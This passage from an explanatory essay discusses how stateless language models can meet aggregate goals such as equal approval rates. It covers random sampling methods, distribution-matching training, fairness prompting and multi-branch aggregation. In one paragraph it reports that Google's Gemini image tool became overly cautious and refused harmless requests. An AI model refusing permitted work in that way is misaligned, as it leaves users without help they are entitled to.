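This is a straight line in *p*, so it is highest at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1 unless the two scores are equal. If A scores even slightly better, the best policy is to always answer A. Like an auditor who sees one decision at a time, a grader that sees one answer at a time can't reward a 70/30 split, because no single answer can have one.

### Drawing the number with code

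The most direct remedy is to have a program make the random draw instead of the model. Many language models can write and run short programs, but the results aren't always random. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models do this, the programs called a standard random-number function without setting its seed, the starting value that determines the whole sequence of numbers. The environment that ran the code apparently used the same seed each time, so separate runs kept producing the same numbers.

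Telling the model to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line needed to do it. Calls made at almost the same moment can still get similar seeds, which matters for an office that submits thousands of files at once. Asking the model to invent a seed doesn't help, because it picks some seeds more often than others, just as it does with numbers.

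A safer method is for the office's own software to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and include it with the file. The model then only has to follow a rule such as "approve if the number is below 0.7". Gu and colleagues found that models are good at converting a random number into an outcome. Given a random number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights passed a test of choosing evenly among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion could turn it into a draw from a bell curve. Qwen3-32B also chose among four directions in line with stated probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

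A model that can state a probability but not follow it can instead write down the chance of approval for each file and leave the draw to a program. In Jang and colleagues' tests of this method with GPT-4o, the results stayed within 0.05 of all five targets. Either arrangement is still stateless, because the random number carries no information about earlier cases.

### String Seed of Thought

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) propose prompting a model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose an answer. The method needs no outside program. For example, a model might write "k7Qz", add up the standard numerical codes of the characters (107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365) and take the last digit, 5. For a 70 per cent chance of approval, it approves if the digit is from 0 to 6, so in this case it approves.

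It may seem odd that a model that can't toss a coin can write a random string. But a string takes many draws, and at each one several characters may have a reasonable chance. Adding the codes together combines these small amounts of randomness. Suppose each character has an even code 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Using one character to decide heads or tails would give a badly biased coin. With *n* characters, the probability that the sum is even differs from one half by

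½ × (2 × 0.75 − 1)^*n*,

which is 25 percentage points for one character and about 0.05 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general bound of this kind, and another for a more elaborate calculation that still works when each character depends on the ones before it.

The experiment covered five models and five targets, with 100 calls per run and ten runs each. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, multiplied by 1,000. The first number in each cell is for an ordinary prompt and the second is for String Seed of Thought. The last row is for a conventional random-number generator, which doesn't score zero because 100 draws rarely match a target exactly.

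| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Three equal options | 10/20/70 | Nine options, one at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 → 3 | 111 → 4 | 136 → 15 | 117 → 16 | 297 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 16 → 4 | 117 → 10 | 61 → 7 | 113 → 10 | 290 → 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 3 → 1 | 86 → 13 | 67 → 10 | 116 → 17 | 62 → 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 2 → 3 | 110 → 2 | 105 → 2 | 109 → 1 | 261 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 → 3 | 70 → 2 | 106 → 5 | 50 → 4 | 138 → 18 |
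| Random-number generator | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The method reduced the error in every case except QwQ-32B's fair coin, which the model already tossed well. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning, came close to the random-number generator. GPT-4o's score of 117 on the 30/70 coin means it gave the more likely answer in every call. Its improved score of 10 still puts its rate roughly 12 points from the target, which is too far for an office with a five-point limit if many of its files are borderline.

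Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion weights may get the arithmetic wrong. A larger model may take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and any bias in that character carries over to the answer. An office using the method would want to save the strings so that an auditor could repeat the calculation. The auditor still couldn't rule out that the file's content affected which string the model wrote. A number drawn by the office's software before the model reads the file avoids this problem.

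### Training on groups of answers

Since instruction training seems to make the probabilities worse, a different kind of training might correct them. Arabi and colleagues adapt group relative policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which is called centring. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

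The model would learn nothing if the reward for a coin flip were a score for how closely the whole group of answers matches the target. Every answer in the group would get the same reward, so centring would turn all the rewards into zero, however far the model was from the target.

Arabi and colleagues' solution, the witness advantage, gives each answer its own share of the group's error. Let *q*(*x*) be the target probability of answer *x* and π(*x*) the model's probability. The squared distance between them is

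*D* = Σ [ π(*x*) − *q*(*x*) ]²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If π(*x*) rises slightly, *D* changes at a rate of 2[π(*x*) − *q*(*x*)]. To reduce *D*, training should therefore reward answer *x* in proportion to 2[*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)]. The model's true probability is usually unknown, so the method estimates it from how often the other answers in the group were the same:

reward for answer *i* = 2 × [ target probability of that answer − its share of the other answers ].

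Suppose the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and a group of 11 answers contains nine As and two Bs.

- For each A, the other ten answers include eight As, a share of 0.8. The reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2.
- For each B, the other ten answers include one B, a share of 0.1. The reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4.

The average reward is (9 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.4)/11, or about −0.09. Subtracting this average gives each A about −0.11 and each B about +0.49, so training makes B more likely.

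The method leaves out the answer it is scoring because including it would make every answer look more common than it is, which hurts rare answers most. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before centring, the rewards on average move the model in the direction that reduces *D* fastest. Centring slightly favours fewer different answers. With 64 answers in a group, this moves the best attainable result at most 0.016 from the target.

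*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, uses the same kind of training but compares four measures of distance from the target. One is the squared distance, as in the witness advantage, except that MaD-RL halves it and includes the answer being scored. The other three are the Jensen–Shannon divergence and two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio between two probabilities instead of the difference. The rewards for the same 11 answers are as follows.

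| Method | Each A before centring | Each B before centring | Each A after centring | Each B after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness advantage | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.11 | +0.49 |
| MaD-RL, squared distance | −0.12 | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| MaD-RL, forward Kullback–Leibler | −0.14 | +0.65 | −0.14 | +0.65 |
| MaD-RL, reverse Kullback–Leibler | −0.16 | +0.50 | −0.12 | +0.54 |
| MaD-RL, Jensen–Shannon | −0.04 | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.15 |

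With only two possible answers, centred rewards must add up to zero over nine As and two Bs, so each B always gains 4.5 times as much as each A loses. The five methods therefore differ only in the size of the rewards. With three or more answers, they can also differ in how they divide the rewards among the answers. Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on tasks with five categories, such as solving mathematics problems in five languages. When the target shares were unequal, the ratio-based and Jensen–Shannon rewards led the model to match them more closely than the squared-distance reward did.

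All these methods have trouble with a model that always gives the same answer. If all 11 answers are A, they get the same reward, and centring again leaves zero. GPT-4o, which answers B about once in 2.5 million calls, would almost never produce the differences in reward that training needs. Kulkarni and colleagues had this problem with their model, which at first wrote nearly all its mathematics solutions in English, so they began by training it on examples from all five categories.

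Arabi and colleagues report how much error remained in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after about an hour of training on one processor. They give median distances from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show after the same number of draws.

| Targets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same types of distribution, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 |
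| New types of distribution | 0.589 | 0.376 |

The first two rows leave out one type of distribution with many rare outcomes. For the coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8 to 4.1 per cent, still about eight times the target. The model's general abilities barely changed, whereas a simpler method that trained it directly on the target probabilities lowered its score on a standard knowledge test by ten points.

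Training worked better on more practical prompts, which involved draws from urns and survey answers with stated percentages. The remaining error on new prompts of the same kinds was 0.04 or less, although the score on the knowledge test fell by about two points. An error of 0.04 would be tolerable in the benefits office, because the parity rule applies its coin toss to only 30 per cent of group B, so the group's expected approval rate would be off by 1.2 percentage points. The error of 0.376 that remained on new types of distribution would put the rate off by about 11 points.

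Even a perfect sampler would get only the expected rates right, because the actual rates across independent draws vary by chance. The office can already do this by comparing a random number with 0.7, without retraining the model. Training is more useful when the choice is hard to separate from the writing, but the witness advantage has so far worked only with outcomes that the researchers could list in advance. When the outcomes can be listed, a program can usually make the draw first and tell the model what to write. In the image task, it could have chosen the gender, ethnicity and coat colour for each prompt and left the model to describe the person.

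## How to give an aggregate goal to an agent

The benefits office's prompt still contains the five-point instruction, although the model can't check whether it is complying. The instruction might move the model's decisions in the right direction anyway, and two experiments show how much movement to expect.

### Telling a model to be fair

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used Google's PaLM 2 S to flag toxic online comments. They wanted equal false positive rates, meaning that the model would flag harmless comments about each religion equally often. With an ordinary prompt, its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments about Jews.

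The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to be as fair as possible. One version was general, another mentioned religious groups, and a third named the group concerned. With these prompts, the false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews were still about 40 per cent higher than for comments about Christians. When a prompt narrowed the gap, the classifier became less accurate.

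A second, smaller model worked better. It adjusts the language model's probability of calling a comment toxic. Its training penalises it for moving far from the original probabilities and for treating harmless comments about different groups differently. By changing the weight of the second penalty, a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which a sentence in a prompt doesn't allow. This correction narrowed the gap without a severe loss of accuracy. It also worked when the researchers moved it to a larger version of PaLM 2, though accuracy fell more.

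Neither arrangement remembers earlier comments, so memory can't explain the difference. The correction model learned its adjustments from a dataset with about 405,000 training comments and labels for the groups they mention. A model can't learn from the words "be fair" that it flags too many comments about Muslims, or how many too many.

The experiment covered one older model and a few handwritten prompts, and better prompts may exist. People often teach a model a task by showing it examples, but Atwood and colleagues point out that no single example is fair or unfair to a group. A set of examples can at least have a rate of favourable outcomes. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluates prompts built from such sets, including one in which half the examples come from the disadvantaged group and half have the favourable outcome. But such a set isn't tied to the office's own applicants,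 so it can't by itself determine the model's approval rates among them.

In the other experiment, reported in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave three models the full list of items at once, with the value each person put on each item, and told them to divide the items fairly. The table compares the models with an algorithm that maximises the product of the values people put on the items they receive. The envy score is the lowest ratio across all pairs of people, capped at 100 per cent. Each ratio divides the value one person puts on their own items by the value they put on the other person's items, leaving out the other person's item that they value most.

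| | Average envy score | Total value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Product-maximising algorithm | 100% | 86% |

Suppose two siblings divide three heirlooms, which the first values at 10 each and the second at 6 each. Giving all three to the first produces the highest total value, 30, but an envy score of zero. Giving one to the second lowers the total to 26 and raises the envy score to 100 per cent. The models tended to choose divisions like the first, though many people would call the second fair.

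When the prompt defined the envy condition and told the models to meet it, their scores rose but still dropped in cases where some people valued everything much more than others did. Cookson and colleagues then posed the same condition as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or sharing. This removed the drop for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude still favoured a high total. All three models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so current models that reason first may do better.

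It therefore seems best to state the exact condition and leave out the word "fair". This helps only if the model can see everything the condition depends on, as these three models could.

### What the instruction must state

"Keep the approval rates within five points" gives a tolerance and leaves almost everything else open. A complete version might read as follows.

| Element | The office's choice |
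|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who completes an application at any branch; a person who reapplies in the same year counts once, with the latest decision |
| Reading of the rate | Running rates, recomputed after every decision |
| Window | 1 January to 31 December, with no check until the office has decided 200 cases from each group |
| Tolerance | Five percentage points in either direction |
| Holder of the count | One program that serves all branches |
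| Source of outcomes | None for approval rates; for error rates, investigations of approved applicants and of a random sample of refused ones |
| Response to a breach | A warning to an official at four points; above five, officials decide all borderline files until the gap is back within the limit |

Each choice can change the result, including the rule about reapplying. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and the office approves 50 of each. If 20 of the refused people in group B apply again and the office refuses them again, group B's approval rate is still 50 per cent of people but about 42 per cent of applications. The gap between the groups is zero if the office counts people, which is well within its limit, but more than eight points if it counts applications.

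What the office needs depends on how the goal is interpreted. Fixed thresholds would be enough for equal expected rates, but for running rates the office needs to keep a count and plan how to respond to a breach.

None of this table needs to go into the prompt. The program holds the totals and gives each call something the model can act on with one file, such as a threshold, a price or a slot. A slot here is an answer that the program has already chosen in case the file turns out to be borderline. For an applicant in group B, the prompt could then be:

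> Estimate the chance that this applicant is eligible. Approve if it is 50 per cent or more, and refuse if it is below 20 per cent. In between, approve. Never approve without proof of identity.

The slot is in the third sentence, which might be "In between, refuse" in the next call. The program could write "approve" in the slot whenever group B's running rate is below group A's. In the population used earlier, 40 per cent of group B scores 0.5 or more and another 30 per cent scores 0.3, so the program can set group B's rate anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent by changing the slot alone, which is enough to match group A's 60 per cent. If the population changes so much that group A's rate falls outside the range the slot can reach, the program also has to move the thresholds, which a constraint price does automatically.

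Anyone with the file and the decision can check whether the model followed each sentence in the new prompt, as with the rule about proof of identity. If an auditor finds the rates too far apart, they can then tell whether the model failed to follow its instructions or the program gave it the wrong ones.

Slots from a prepared list are also the easiest form to use when many copies of the model work in parallel. A threshold or price based on the running count goes out of date during a large batch because every file in the batch gets the same number.

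The new prompt leaves out both the five-point limit and the applicant's group. If it included them, the model might adjust its scores to even out the approval rates, which the program already does. Suppose the office uses the fixed parity rule from earlier, which approves 60 per cent of each group, and the model adds 0.2 to every score in group B. The rule would then approve 90 per cent of group B, including two-thirds of the people with only a 10 per cent chance of being eligible. The model could still infer the group from the file and adjust for it, but the new prompt gives it no reason to. The office would also have to make sure that it can legally set different thresholds or slots for different groups.

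### Picturing everyone who might write

Another approach is to let the model reason about its whole policy instead of the case in front of it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, includes a passage on this. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude.

In the passage, 1,000 different users ask which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. Anthropic concludes that Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. It wants Claude to be more hesitant if the request is for step-by-step instructions for making such a gas, since that wording more clearly suggests harm. Because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions are "more like policies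 than individual choices", and it should look for the best response to everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the senders could do little harm with the answer.

In the terms used here, Anthropic is asking the model to work out a good fixed rule. Let *h* be the share of senders who would misuse an answer, *b* the benefit to each of the others, and *c* the harm from each misuse. Answering is better than refusing on average if

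(1 − *h*) × *b* > *h* × *c*.

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 500, the two sides are equal when one sender in 501 would misuse the answer. The absent-minded driver reasons the same way when choosing one probability for every exit. A decider without memory needs only this reasoning when the goal is just a sum of benefits and harms over people. The reasoning also affects how a refusal is worded. Anthropic suggests that when nearly all senders are innocent, Claude can decline without implying that this sender has bad intentions.

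The result depends on how accurately the model estimates who is sending the request. If one in 1,000 senders would misuse the answer, giving it to 1,000 people produces a net benefit of 499. If the true share is one in 100, it produces a net harm of 4,010. The model gives the same answer in both cases, and its later calls receive no information about what happened. A description of the service in the prompt can improve the estimate, but someone outside the conversation has to check whether the estimate is right. Anthropic says it gives Claude more specific guidelines for a similar reason, because the company can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal.

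The benefits office could ask the model to imagine 1,000 applicants from each group and choose thresholds that give both groups the same approval rate. If the model pictured the scores correctly, it might arrive at the parity rule. But it would have to guess how scores are distributed in this particular town, and a good rule for one town can fail badly in another. Each call would also reason from scratch. One call might choose a threshold of 0.5 for group A and the next 0.7, so two applicants from that group with the same score could arbitrarily get different decisions. The office could prevent this by putting last year's score distributions in the prompt, but with those figures it could calculate the thresholds once and put them in the prompt instead.

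Even a perfect picture of the population can't guarantee a realised count, because it describes an average and the real group will usually differ from that by chance. If each of 1,000 senders has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing an answer, the average is one misuse, but there is a 37 per cent chance of none and a 26 per cent chance of at least two. This variation doesn't matter for the question about chemicals, where nobody needs the number of misuses to hit a target, but it matters to the office, because imagining 1,000 applicants can't show whether chance has already pushed the real gap past five points.

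Anthropic wrote the passage for requests with unclear intentions, not for approval rates, so this is no criticism of it. The constitution also addresses an aggregate effect, the risk that an AI talking to so many people could make their views more alike. One of its remedies, offering balanced perspectives where relevant, can work one conversation at a time because a single reply can include several points of view.

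### A range of people in every picture

A picture of one person can't show a range of people. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to create images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) explains why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

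Anthis and colleagues describe the best-known failures, in which Gemini varied the race and gender of soldiers and political figures from periods of American and European history when nearly all were white men. They add that outsiders complained that they knew little about the mechanism behind the images, and Raghavan doesn't describe it either.

The two harmless requests in Google's explanation differ in an important way. A picture of a football team can show a range of people by itself, so a rule for single outputs is enough. A range of dog walkers can appear only across many pictures, which makes it a population-level specification, and Google's account suggests that its population was too broad. Suppose users request 1,000 pictures of one person each. In 900 the request leaves the person's gender open, and in 100 it calls for a man, such as a particular king. The goal "half should be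 women" then has at least three meanings:

| Population for the goal | Women in the 900 open pictures | Women in the 100 pictures that call for a man |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that leave gender open | 450 | 0 |
| All pictures, without changing what users ask for | 500 | 0 |
| Every request separately | 450 | 50 |

Only the last version puts women in the 50 pictures where they contradict the request. Its total is exactly on target, so a check of the overall rate wouldn't reveal the mistake. The first version is probably what most users would want, and it requires deciding for each request whether it leaves gender open. A language model can make that judgement without knowing anything about the other 999 requests.

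Someone must still choose the target. Anthis and colleagues leave open whether search results for "CEO" should show men, women and other genders equally or reflect the chief executives in the user's area. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) makes this choice explicit. For each request that names an occupation, a language model lists demographic groups and their proportions, along with its sources and confidence. The system records these answers. If the statistics are missing or the confidence is low, it uses equal shares of skin types from the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin by colour and reaction to sunlight. The researchers test equal targets, moderately uneven ones and extreme ones that give most or all of the weight to a single group. They include the extreme targets to test how well the system can be controlled, not because they consider them fair.

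A written target gives critics something specific to dispute, which Gemini's users didn't have. A program should sample the group for each open request, as with the earlier descriptions of people in coats. Checking the result is harder than counting approvals because, as Anthis and colleagues note, a generated picture may not clearly show any particular race or ethnicity.

### Two fair branches and an unfair total

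So far, one program has kept the count for the whole office. Suppose instead that the office has two branches, each with its own copy of the model and its own count, and each keeps its approval rates equal.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% and 80% |
| Branch 2 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% and 20% |
| Both | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 68% and 32% |

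Both branches have perfect parity, and the office as a whole has a gap of 36 points. When each of two branches treats the groups equally, the overall gap is

(branch 1's rate − branch 2's rate) × (share of group A that applies to branch 1 − share of group B that applies to branch 1).

Here that is 0.6 × 0.6. If people keep applying where they do now, the branches' approval rates could differ by at most about eight points for the total to be within five points. The gap also disappears if both branches receive the same mix of applicants, so an office that handles files online could send each file to a branch at random.

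Groups can have equal approval rates overall but unequal rates within a branch, too. Suppose branch 1 approves 40 of its 80 applicants from group A and 16 of its 20 from group B, while branch 2 approves 10 of 20 from group A and 34 of 80 from group B. Both groups have an overall rate of 50 per cent, but branch 1 has a gap of 30 points. The office has to decide which population its goal covers, and there is a case for each. If branch 2 approves fewer people only because its town has less money, its staff can reasonably say that they treat all their applicants alike. An applicant from group B can reply that the office decided how much money each town would get.

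Telling each branch about the overall gap isn't enough to close it. Branch 1 could close it alone by approving all 20 of its applicants from group B and only 32 of the 80 from group A. Branch 2 could also close it alone, by approving 52 applicants from group B instead of 16. If both act at once, the office approves 36 people from group A and 72 from group B, a gap of 36 points in the other direction. The branches need either a shared plan or a single program that makes the corrections.

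If each branch also has a fixed budget, 80 approvals at branch 1 and 20 at branch 2, even a shared plan fails. Even if branch 1 approves all 20 of its group B applicants and branch 2 gives all 20 of its approvals to group B, group B gets only 40 approvals and group A gets 60. Only someone who can move money between the branches can narrow the gap further.

It would therefore make little sense to hold the copies of the model, or the staff of either branch, responsible for the total. Each can be held responsible for following the threshold or slot it received. The model's developer can be held responsible for how reliably the model does this, and Anthis and colleagues call for clearer standards of developer responsibility. But the developer doesn't know who applies to which branch. Anthropic says that businesses that accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude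 on their own platforms, and that Claude needn't act as if it were the last line of defence against misuse. Responsibility for the total belongs with whoever can see all the counts and change all the rules, which here is the head office.

The same applies when one agent hands out work to others. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which a copy of Claude can direct several subagents and receive their results. The directing agent can then keep the total, preferably using a program to count, while a subagent that sees only its own files cannot. If the two branches were separate landlords, neither could keep the total. Each could truthfully report equal approval rates, and only a regulator or researcher who collected the figures from both could find the 36-point gap.
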